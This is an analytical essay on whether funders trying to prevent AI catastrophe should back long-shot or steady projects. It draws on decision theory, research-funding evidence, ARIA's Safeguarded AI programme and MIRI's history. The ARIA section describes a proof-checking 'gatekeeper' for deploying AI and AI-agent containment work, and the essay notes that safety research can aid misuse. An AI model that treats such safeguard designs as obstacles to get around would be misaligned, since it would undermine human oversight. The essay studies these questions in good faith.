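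Pettigrew then imagines a charity, the Happy Future Fund, that works for a long and happy future. For every six units of probability that a donation takes from early extinction, three go to the long happy future, two to the fairly good one and one to the long miserable one. He includes the miserable future because people who try to secure a long and happy future may secure one that is long but not happy. His example of protective work that can help cause a disaster is research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them, and he says AI safety research carries a similar risk. People who work out the worst uses of a technology may end up writing instructions for someone else. This risk applies to steady work as well as to long shots.

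To include such a future, let h be the chance that the long shot turns extinction into a long miserable future, and t how much worse that is than extinction, on a scale where survival is worth 1. The condition becomes

p(1 − s) − qs − ht > g.

The new term doesn't shrink when s is small. Suppose the baseline is 5%, steady work is useless, and a long shot has a 2% chance of saving a doomed world and no chance of ruining one that would have survived. The long shot is worth 1.9 percentage points before the new term is subtracted. If the miserable future is as bad as survival is good (t = 1), the project is harmful when h exceeds 1.9%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 0.19%. Buying out compute chokepoints should be examined closely for this reason too, because it would put control over advanced AI into very few hands.

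Pettigrew goes further, because he thinks expected value is the wrong rule. His example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who can visit one reserve where she's sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. She values every species equally. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 50, but it seems reasonable for her to take the 49. Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows this. In this theory, a cautious person gives a possible improvement less weight than its probability, for example by squaring the probability. Sheila's gamble is then worth a quarter of 100, or 25.

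If survival and extinction are the only possible outcomes, squaring the chance of survival doesn't change which project the funder should choose, because the same project still ranks highest. With a third outcome, squaring matters a great deal. Suppose all good futures are worth 1, extinction 0 and the miserable future −1, and that the miserable future is very unlikely. For small changes, the squaring rule then weights a gain in the chance of a good future in proportion to that chance, but weights an increase in the chance of the miserable future almost fully. If the chance of a good future is 50%, a project has to add more than two percentage points to it for each point it adds to the chance of the miserable one to be worthwhile under this rule. If the chance is 5%, the project has to add more than 20.

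This is the opposite of the proposal's advice, because it implies that the gloomier funders are, the more careful they should be. The Happy Future Fund, which adds five units of good futures for each unit of misery, fails the test if the chance of a good future is below about 20%. At 5%, the rule even favours an organisation that works for a painless end to humanity. Pettigrew knows that many readers will find this troubling, but he argues that moral decisions should reflect how the people affected feel about risk, with extra weight for the most risk-averse.

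One reply is that almost anyone would think it insane to end humanity to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk of a terrible future if a wonderful one was far more likely. Buchak's theory is attractive mainly because it fits ordinary judgments like Sheila's, so a clash with an even firmer ordinary judgment counts heavily against it. Defenders can answer that expected value has strange results too, since maximizing it may mean raising the chance of a billion-year future by one in 10^14 instead of saving a million lives today. The reply still seems stronger when the case for a rule rests so much on intuition. But a funder who rejects Pettigrew's rule and sticks to expected value still has to subtract ht.

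### Damage to other people's work

An unusual project can also hurt people who had nothing to do with it. If it ends in scandal or ridicule, officials may stop returning calls from anyone who works on AI safety. The proposal responds to this objection by arguing that extinction is the default outcome whether or not the field damages its reputation.

That would be a complete answer if s were zero. At a baseline of 5%, the answer depends on where the 5% comes from. Suppose four of the five percentage points depend on other people's steady work, and a long shot has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that halves what that work achieves. The expected loss is 0.2 percentage points. To make up for it, the long shot needs a chance of saving the world of just over 0.2%, which is very high for a single grant. A small grant can cause as big a scandal as a large one, so the problem is worst for the cheap,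 odd projects that are otherwise easiest to justify.

The author's answer therefore holds when the field's steady work as a whole contributes almost nothing to the chance of survival, not merely when the next steady grant would achieve little. The flood of money that Leicht expects could push g close to zero while existing work remains very valuable, and a scandal would put all of that work at risk.

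PauseAI has faced this kind of spillover. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts how the group had to condemn an attacker who had posted in its Discord chat server. The case shows how easily outsiders connect a group with someone on its fringes, though not how much influence PauseAI lost. The article also attributes the field's weak connection with the public to its insularity, which suggests that avoiding unfamiliar allies has drawbacks too.

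Conventional projects can also cause backlash. Leicht warns that political donations can provoke opponents and arouse suspicion if they are too visible and go to too few groups. He says prominent spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI at all. A funder who rejects every odd project and gives the money to one well-known lobbying group may therefore do more damage than one who funds a few of them.

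How the people involved behave matters more than how odd their project is. In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, a grantmaker lists looking weird to outsiders and mild conflicts of interest among the things that aren't particularly important, but is wary of people who show signs of low integrity or have let their reputation slip. That seems about right. A budget for work that nobody thinks will succeed is also likely to attract some applicants who mainly want the money, since failure won't reveal their motive.

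A funder can limit the damage by working through an organisation with some standing. The donor in *Why I funded PIBBSS* chose PIBBSS partly because it seemed the most reputable place for weird ideas. This suits speculative research, which can fail without attracting much attention. It helps less with buying out compute chokepoints or sheltering whistleblowers, because those projects can't work without making powerful enemies.

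## Risk-tolerant science funding: does accepting failure produce more breakthroughs?

The 2026 proposal assumes that the best results from unusual projects are better than the best from conventional ones, even though most unusual projects fail. A wider range of outcomes usually includes worse results too, so it helps only if the funder can avoid the bad ones. In science a funder often can, by funding several projects, keeping the best result and discarding the rest.

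### When only the best result counts

The economist Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out how to search under those conditions. An organisation has several possible projects, each with a known cost and a known range of results. It tries them one at a time, can stop whenever it likes, and uses only the best result it has found. Weitzman proved that it should give each project a score, z, which solves

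cost = E[max(X − z, 0)].

X is the project's uncertain result, and the right-hand side is the average amount by which X beats z, counting zero when it falls short. If the organisation already had a result worth z, trying the project would only just be worth the cost. The organisation should try the project with the highest z first and stop once it has a result better than the z of every untried project.

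Suppose two projects cost 1 each. One yields 10 for certain, and the other has a 20% chance of yielding 50 and otherwise yields nothing, so both yield 10 on average. Let z be the fallback payoff at which a project's expected improvement over that fallback equals its cost. For the sure project, 10 − z = 1, so z = 9. For the long shot, 0.2 × (50 − z) = 1, so z = 45. The long shot should go first because its z is higher.

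Trying the long shot first adds only 0.2 to the average net return, despite the gap between 9 and 45. If the organisation starts with the long shot, it pays for the sure project only when the long shot fails, and it nets 16.2 on average. If it starts with the sure project, it should still try the long shot afterwards, and it nets 16 on average. An organisation that can afford only one project nets an average of 9 whichever it chooses. Most of the benefit therefore comes from being able to try both. Weitzman's rule determines which project to try first, but it doesn't imply that a funder with a single grant should prefer the long shot.

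Bad results have no effect on z, because the organisation can ignore anything worse than what it already has. That changes if a project can destroy what the organisation has. Weitzman noted that the model can include a "catastrophic accident" that wipes out all rewards and ends the search. In the example, an organisation that starts with nothing should still try the long shot first unless the risk of an accident is above about 42%. If it already has a result worth 40, it should try the long shot only if the risk is below about 2.4%.

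The rule poses a further problem for a funder who cares only about preventing a catastrophe. For a project that costs c and has a probability p of a success worth R, the formula becomes z = R − c/p. If success in any one of several projects would avert the catastrophe, R is the same for all of them, and the funder should start with the one with the highest chance of success for its cost. A project with a 10% chance then comes before an equally expensive one with a 1% chance. Long shots go first only if they would achieve more than steady work when they succeed, for example because steady work can't remove most of the danger.

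Results in safety work may also add up. Better security and better monitoring can both reduce a risk, so a funder who found one would still want the other. Weitzman's model has no binding deadline and doesn't allow for funding projects in parallel, which governments later did with Covid-19 vaccines.

### Howard Hughes investigators and their flops

The search rule assumes that the range of possible results is known. The best-known evidence on whether tolerance of failure widens that range comes from American biomedical research. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funds people instead of projects. It appoints them for five years, reviews them fairly leniently the first time, and phases out their money over two years if it doesn't renew them. The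 National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, typically gives grants of three to five years for specified projects, and a scientist who doesn't win a renewal can lose the money at once.

Azoulay and colleagues compared about 70 investigators whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with about 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They chose prize winners because HHMI appoints outstanding scientists, so a comparison with ordinary NIH grant holders would mostly show how well HHMI chooses. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate how likely HHMI was to appoint them, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the appointees. They then compared the change in each group's output after the appointments, which removes any fixed difference between the groups.

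By the study's preferred estimates, HHMI funding raised the number of papers scientists published by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited paper from before their appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. They also changed research topics more.

Azoulay and colleagues took the flops as a sign that these scientists were taking more risks, rather than just being rising stars who would have done better anyway. The flops seem to be weaker evidence for this than they suggest. The number of flops grew about as fast as the total number of papers, so the average paper was no more likely to flop, but it was about 40% more likely to reach the top 1%. A funder should be pleased with that combination, but we'd also expect it if HHMI had picked people who were about to do better work. Weighting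 by past record can't correct for promise that a selection panel noticed but the record didn't show.

HHMI investigators also had more funding and more freedom to change direction. The study measures the effect of the whole package, so it can't show how much of the 96% is due to tolerance of failure.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of success, because they depend on a field's size and on fashion, and a famous funder's name may attract them. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) tested the effect of a funder's name by looking at papers that HHMI investigators had published before their appointment. Citations to those papers rose only slightly and briefly after the appointment, so prestige probably explains little of the difference. A more serious limitation is that a paper in the top 1% usually falls far short of a discovery that changes the course of events.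 Even if tolerating failure doubles the frequency of one-in-a-hundred results, it may have a much smaller or larger effect on the frequency of one-in-a-million results.

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) examined a much larger body of research, looking at the links that biomedical and chemistry papers draw between chemicals. Highly cited papers, and papers by winners of 137 different prizes, contained a larger share of rare, novel links than papers in general. This is better evidence than a list of famous gambles that paid off, because it compares successful papers with the rest of the published literature. But it leaves out projects that never led to a paper. If novel papers were twice as likely as conventional ones to become hits, but only 40% of novel projects led to a paper, compared with 90% of conventional ones, a novel project would be slightly less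 likely than a conventional one to produce a hit.

### Why scientists and reviewers play safe

Reviewers are part of the reason funders support so little risky work, even if it produces more of the best results. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2016), who randomly assigned reviewers to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. Because assignment was random, harsher reviewers can't explain the gap, but the novel proposals may have deserved their lower scores. The 2026 paper adds a newer worry, that automation lets researchers adapt faster to whatever reviewers reward.

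Replacing the reviewers would not be enough, because scientists also have reasons to avoid risk. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, explain this with a model from the economics of contracts. The scientific community can see whether a project succeeded, but it can't see how hard the researcher worked or how risky the project was. A failure may mean she tried something difficult, or that she did very little. To make researchers work, the community has to reward results, which pushes researchers towards projects that reliably produce them.

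Suppose a researcher would give up £10,000 to avoid a year of hard work. A safe project succeeds 90% of the time if she works hard and never if she doesn't, so a bonus of just over £11,000 for success is enough to motivate her. A risky project succeeds only 20% of the time, so the bonus has to be more than £50,000, and four out of five people who work hard will get no bonus. If she dislikes uncertainty, the bonus has to be larger still. Paying her even when she fails would protect her from bad luck, but it would remove her reason to work hard.

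Gross and Bergstrom conclude that very large rewards for major discoveries could lead researchers to take the risks that are best for science, but would leave those researchers worse off. Scientists largely decide how jobs and prestige in their field are awarded, so they have little reason to adopt such a system.

Caution can spread even if nobody responds to incentives. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulated a community in which successful laboratories are more likely to pass on their methods. Risk-taking was more likely to take over when successful risky projects earned more credit, but a higher average payoff for risky laboratories was not always enough, because their results also varied more. The suggested remedy is again to raise the rewards for risky successes. That requires someone to decide which successes were risky, which is hard afterwards because good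 ideas tend to look obvious by then.

HHMI partly avoids the problem Gross and Bergstrom describe. Its investigators have already shown that they work hard, and it judges them over many years, so it learns little from a bad year or two. This suggests the results may not extend to funders who support unknown people with odd ideas, because those funders have much less evidence for judging a newcomer who fails.

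New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer grants by lottery since 2013, drawing at random from proposals that pass a basic check. Reviewers can still reject a strange proposal at that stage, but they can't mark it down once it has passed. The case for lotteries rests mostly on saving effort and possibly being fairer. It is much less clear whether they produce more breakthroughs. If 1% of normal grants led to a breakthrough and a lottery doubled that to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the results would take years.

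### From ordinary science to catastrophe

On balance, the HHMI evidence makes it plausible that able people produce more outstanding work when funders give them time and don't punish early failures. A funder worried about catastrophe can use that lesson when deciding how to support researchers. The evidence is a much weaker argument for choosing speculative projects, because HHMI didn't choose projects.

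The study also gives ratios, but the funder needs to know the absolute chance of success. Doubling a 2% chance of averting a catastrophe would be an enormous achievement, but if the chance started at one in a billion, steady work would usually still be the better grant after the doubling.

Delay also matters less in ordinary science. If a line of research takes thirty years instead of ten, the discovery is still useful when it comes, and someone else may make it in the meantime. An HHMI investigator could spend five years on an idea that didn't work and then have two more years to find other support. A pessimist who expects a catastrophe within five years can't give researchers that much time.

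A failed safeguard can also do much more damage than a failed biology project. The biology project usually wastes some money and a few years of people's careers, so the funder can keep the best result and forget the rest. But if a safeguard fails after people have come to rely on it, they may have taken risks they would otherwise have avoided. Weitzman's rule then applies only if the calculation includes the harm from the accident.

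Rewarding success is even harder when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe. A community can pay a large prize for a cure, because everyone can see that it works. But if a catastrophe doesn't happen, people will disagree about whether any particular project prevented it. So the funder has to judge intermediate results, which again favors work that reliably produces something to show.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

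The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government agency created to fund high-risk research. Its Safeguarded AI programme is a long shot aimed at preventing a catastrophe. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). He began with the risk of human extinction from AI and argued that most current safety techniques bring only incremental benefits. For example, if testers ask a model thousands of questions and find no dangerous behaviour, that gives little assurance about the questions they didn't ask.

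Dalrymple wanted mathematical guarantees instead, through what he called a "gatekeeper". Human experts and AI systems would first build a mathematical model of the setting where a new AI system would work, such as an electricity grid, and write down what counts as safe. They might require, for example, that the chance of the system harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing be below one in 10,000. AI would then search for a proof that the new system meets the requirement under all the starting conditions the model treats as plausible. A simple program that people had verified separately would check the proof, and only a system that passed would go into use. Nobody would need to trust the AI that found the proof, but they would still have to trust the model of the world, since a proof about a mistaken model guarantees very little.

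Dalrymple said that very little research was going into such guarantees because most people thought them impossible or impractical. His most ambitious hope was that success would make it rational for the leading AI companies and countries to agree to use advanced AI only inside systems with these guarantees. This required the method to be feasible, defend humanity against rogue AIs, be ready in under 15 years and bring enough economic benefit along the way. The leading players also had to agree. If each of these five conditions had a 50% chance of being met given the ones before it, the whole plan would have about a 3% chance of working.

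He also meant the programme to show that AI with guarantees could outperform existing methods in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. Even a partial success could therefore be useful to ARIA, which isn't true of many long shots.

Dalrymple also saw that success could do harm, because a reliable method for making AI follow arbitrary specifications would also help people with bad intentions. He therefore wanted the machine-learning work done in a secure environment, with a board deciding what to release. Work on the mathematical tools would be public.

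ARIA backed the programme with £59 million and included points at which work could stop. Dalrymple expected to let theorists switch to better problems every few months. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* announcement describes a £14.2 million call for software tools, with projects lasting 27 or 30 months and a "go/no-go" decision after the first 12. For the machine-learning part, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded projects.

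Long shots cost less on average if funders review them partway through and stop the ones that are clearly failing. Suppose a project costs £1 million, 80% of such projects fail, and half of the failures are recognisable after the first £400,000. A funder who stops those projects then spends £760,000 per project on average, and can start about 30% more projects with the same budget. The funder saves this money only if it is willing to stop projects, which is often harder than setting a review date.

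ARIA did stop the machine-learning part, outside its own schedule. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that four or five leading AI models in a row had turned out more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably select none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

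Cancelling was sensible if a grant is judged by the difference it makes. The abilities were as useful as before, but £18 million would add little if they were going to be developed anyway. Cancelling before the award also limited the loss to the cost of the proposals. Many funders would have found it easier to pick the best applicant and carry on.

ARIA later dropped its planned second round of grants for applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. Those grants were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of using AI than giving everyone access to a general chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous, dual-use AI might not become openly available. The agency let the first-round projects finish.

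Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. In May 2026 she published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*. She judged that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools. The new aim is to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, by using AI to prove that important software is free of whole classes of flaws.

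There is better evidence that this can work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity proposals cites an American military research programme whose verified software withstood determined attacks, including on a crewed helicopter. The obstacle has been the labour required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI may greatly reduce that labour. In a recent benchmark, ordinary language models produced verified programs for 27% to 82% of tasks, depending on the programming language.

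The cybersecurity projects have frequent stopping points too. Each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing a new target. ARIA set aside £20 million in May and later backed eight projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

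The new plan risks speeding up the AI progress that upset the original one. ARIA is releasing the tools openly, and Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use them to train better models, which would in turn make the tools more useful.

The programme shows that a funder can back a long shot and still be free to drop it, but also that a deadline can undermine the attempt. Dalrymple allowed up to 15 years for his most ambitious goal, but ARIA changed course within about two, before anyone could find out whether a gatekeeper would work. The cybersecurity projects run until November 2027, a month before the programme is due to end. If they succeed, some widely used software will be much harder to attack. That would be valuable, but it is closer to steady risk reduction than to the breakthrough ARIA first set out to fund.

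## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: long-shot theory by people who expected to fail

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit, spent most of two decades on long-shot research aimed at preventing an AI catastrophe, under leaders who mostly expected to fail. Nate Soares, who later ran it, reportedly put the chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5% in 2014. Some of his colleagues were less pessimistic. One of them surveyed MIRI's researchers in about 2021, and the five who replied put the risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Under the numbers in the first section's example, the three who gave the lowest estimates should have preferred the steady work and the other two the long shot.

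Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It originally aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. He then decided this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical research.

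### What a theory of agents was for

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the research plan. Nobody knew what design a very capable AI would have, so MIRI looked for basic concepts and theory that engineers could later apply to any design. It studied agents in general, meaning anything that forms beliefs about the world and chooses actions to reach a goal. The open problems included how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

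MIRI hoped to develop a theory that would let engineers understand an AI system well enough to predict its behaviour in situations that no test had covered. Dalrymple's gatekeeper, described in the previous section, depends on people who can write down what counts as safe. MIRI was working on the more basic question of what it means for a machine to reason well. The theory could prevent a catastrophe only if MIRI finished it in time, it applied to the AI that companies actually built, and those companies used it.

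The best-known result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a 10% chance to its being a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what they know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces that requirement with one that a reasoner with limited time can meet. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. A reasoner who gives a statement a 50% chance has to buy or sell its shares at 50 cents. The prices are acceptable if no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits over time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets this condition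 and prove that it has many other desirable properties. For example, it learns to give a 10% chance to a distant digit of π being a 7 if it has no quick way to predict the digits. But the algorithm uses computing power inefficiently and may take extremely long to reach good answers, and they call it "ultimately impractical".

This was an advance on an old problem, but nobody could use it to make an AI system safer. A funder had to guess whether it was a step towards something people could use.

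### A sceptical funder

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, after an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five recent results it considered among its best. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research plan. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and its research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other work the funder could support. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years.

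The advisers also largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. This should have worried pessimists more than the comparison with a graduate student, because people who expect a catastrophe soon have the most reason to want a long shot, and this one was least likely to work if they were right about the timing. Ten years later, the leading AI systems all rely on deep learning.

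Open Philanthropy funded MIRI anyway, partly because it didn't trust its own verdict. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess the results. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with drawing attention to the alignment problem early, and expected it to bring more people and more varied ideas into the field. But it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any grant from zero to $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and it chose an amount that would signal its mixed opinion.

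MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. The prediction came true, which makes the reviews hard for a funder to interpret. If MIRI was right about the reason, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the quality of its research. But an organisation at a dead end could have made the same prediction and received the same poor reviews.

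The next grant, in 2017, was $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' opinions, but it now had a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", especially as it was so different from other work. This is the simplest argument for long shots, but nobody can compare it with the argument for another grant without a figure for the chance.

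Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019), and then $7.7 million in 2020. A committee set both amounts by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. The 2020 grant was MIRI's largest to date. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, it covered about 60% of what MIRI (2020) expected to spend over two years.

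### The project that "largely failed"

By then, MIRI was putting most of its effort into a search it had begun in 2017, rather than the theory that the reviewers had examined. It was looking for a new way to build AI without gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting them in many small steps. It hoped to find forms of machine thinking that people could inspect and understand. It kept most of this work private, for fear of helping others build dangerous AI sooner, so outsiders could hardly judge it.

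MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) came out eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant. In it, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing mainly on it. He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. It had also moved too slowly, given how soon he thought human-level AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others looked for new approaches. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year and continued its work on agent theory.

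Soares argued that a field with a deadline should give up on slow work and try something else. ARIA benefited from the same willingness to stop, which is harder for people who have spent more than three years on their own idea. But a failed attempt is more useful if it shows others what to avoid. MIRI had published little of the work and couldn't tell which of three very different explanations was right, so other researchers could learn almost nothing from it.

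After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI announced in early 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and after ChatGPT's release, politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. It thought the policy work was very unlikely to save us, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. The announcement included a dissenting view that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and one reader feared that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical work.

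In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller, and MIRI's governance researchers drafted an agreement of the kind it wants. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, only a little of it on technical alignment research. In 2026 it launched AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and its governance team wrote six papers for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). MIRI has also collected statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures as evidence that China is willing to engage. MIRI says members of Congress have told it that the book influenced their thinking, but no government has agreed to a halt.

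### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky published his best-known statement of despair, an essay usually called "Death with Dignity", on April Fool's Day 2022, between the failed project and the turn to policy. He told readers that survival was practically out of reach and that they should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that only the title and one closing answer were jokes.

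In the essay, a project earns dignity by raising the log-odds of survival, the scale on which equal steps multiply the odds equally. Yudkowsky chose this scale mostly for morale. Doubling the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% adds only a hundredth of a percentage point, which feels like nothing, but it earns about as much dignity as raising the chance from 1% to 2%. He still considered the effect on the probability itself when deciding how hard to work. He says he fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, where a given gain in log-odds raises the probability most, and now tries a little less hard.

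Averaging dignity points can mislead a funder when a project's results are uncertain. In the first section's example, the steady work adds more to the log-odds on average than the long shot, so a funder who does this will always choose the steady work. But at a baseline of 1.8%, the long shot raises the log-odds of the overall chance of survival by 1.3, compared with 0.5 for the steady work. The funder has to average the chances of survival before converting to log-odds.

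Despite the essay's gloom, Yudkowsky rejects the inference that, since we are doomed otherwise, we should bet on any clever scheme that could work. He first warns about its effect on people's thinking. A planner sets aside a fact that would sink the scheme, because if it's true everyone is dead anyway, and then does the same with another. Three assumptions with a 10% chance each (given that the earlier ones hold) have a 0.1% chance of all being true. If the baseline chance of survival is 1%, a scheme with a 0.1% chance of saving a doomed world adds about 0.1 percentage points, the same as steady work that raises the chance of survival by a tenth. The planner, who has stopped counting the assumptions, still thinks of the scheme as the only hope. Yudkowsky says that if such an argument for an improbable assumption were ever sound, people could use it only once.

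This is a warning about human error. A funder who multiplies the probabilities correctly can still choose the 0.1% scheme if nothing else is better. Yudkowsky doesn't oppose long shots in general, either. He defends MIRI's own research in the same essay, arguing that nobody could be sure the problem was too hard until someone had seriously tried to solve it.

### Why promising schemes disappoint

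Yudkowsky also thinks people's first impressions of a scheme's chances are far too high. In an untested field like this one, he says, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working has practically none, and even one he felt sure about might work only half the time. He doesn't derive these figures, but part of this overestimation has a precise explanation.

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if a funder's estimates are right on average, the project with the highest estimate will usually disappoint, because an estimate is more likely to come out on top if its error happened to be in the project's favour. The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would believe about a typical project before looking at this one. If both the prior and the errors follow normal curves, and the prior mean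 is 0, the corrected estimate is

estimate × prior spread²/(prior spread² + noise²).

With a prior spread of 1 and noise of 3, both standard deviations, an estimate of 5 shrinks to 5 × 1/(1 + 9), or 0.5. If a funder compares ten such projects, the highest estimate will average about 4.9, but the true value of that project will average only about 0.49.

If every estimate is equally noisy, the correction lowers them all by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when a funder compares a long shot with steady work, because the value of steady work is usually easier to estimate. Suppose a steady project has an estimate of 1 with noise of 0.5. Its corrected value is 0.8, which is higher than the corrected value of the long shot with an estimate of 5.

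How large the correction is depends on the prior. A normal curve with a spread of 1 practically rules out a true value of 15, so the funder has to treat an estimate of 15 as mostly error. If a few projects are that valuable, the estimate is more credible. The table compares the normal prior with a heavier-tailed one, in which 99% of projects come from the same curve and 1% come from a curve ten times as wide. The noise is 3 in both cases.

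| Estimate | Corrected, normal prior | Corrected, heavier-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 18.3 |

Under the heavier-tailed prior, a project with an estimate of 5 is still almost certainly an ordinary one that looks good by chance, but a project with an estimate of 20 is almost certainly one of the rare exceptions, because ordinary projects hardly ever get estimates that high. Defenders of long shots can fairly say that research is like this, with a few discoveries worth far more than the rest.

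But the errors may have heavy tails too. If one estimate in a hundred is ten times as noisy as the others, an estimate of 20 should be corrected to 6.7 rather than 18.3. Such noisy estimates are probably more common than that in speculative work on AI, since a single mistaken assumption can make an entire approach worthless. A large estimate is therefore convincing only if the funder has some reason to rule out a large mistake.

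The curse may also have affected the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy had already consulted about a dozen people on MIRI's research, and the most enthusiastic of many opinions tends to be too enthusiastic even if nobody is biased. The reviewer's standing was a reason to give their opinion more weight, but Open Philanthropy would still have learned more by getting a second review from someone equally good.

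The optimizer's curse assumes estimates that are right on average, whereas Yudkowsky thinks they are mostly too optimistic. Inventors tend to overlook ways a scheme could fail, and he expects there to be many ways for advanced AI to fail that nobody can test in advance. A funder who agrees should lower the estimate before applying the formula. But his drop from 40% to almost nothing looks too steep as a general rule. A funder who applied it consistently would reject nearly every attempt on a hard problem, including those Yudkowsky thinks somebody had to make.

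### Desperate schemes and unexpected good news

Yudkowsky next objects that desperate schemes usually do harm because of the kind of people who invent them. Someone who answers every criticism with "we're all doomed anyway" has stopped looking for flaws, so they will also miss the ones that cause harm.

The risk that a scheme backfires should matter less when survival is already unlikely. If the chance of survival is 1% and steady work is useless, a scheme can be up to 99 times as likely to ruin that chance as to save the world before it does more harm than good. But after the funder corrects the estimate, the scheme with three assumptions has only a 0.1% chance of success, so a 10% chance of ruining the remaining hope is enough to make it harmful on balance. Clever people can also be wrong about whether their work helps or harms, since Yudkowsky spent MIRI's first years trying to hasten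 the technology he now wants to stop.

He also thinks desperate schemes use up the people and money that would be needed if things unexpectedly went well. He expects that any world that survives will do so because some surprise makes the problem easier, and that the people who benefit from it will be those who stayed realistic and kept their resources. For example, he wanted a group of trustworthy people able to run large machine learning projects in secret, because exploiting almost any lucky discovery would require such a group.

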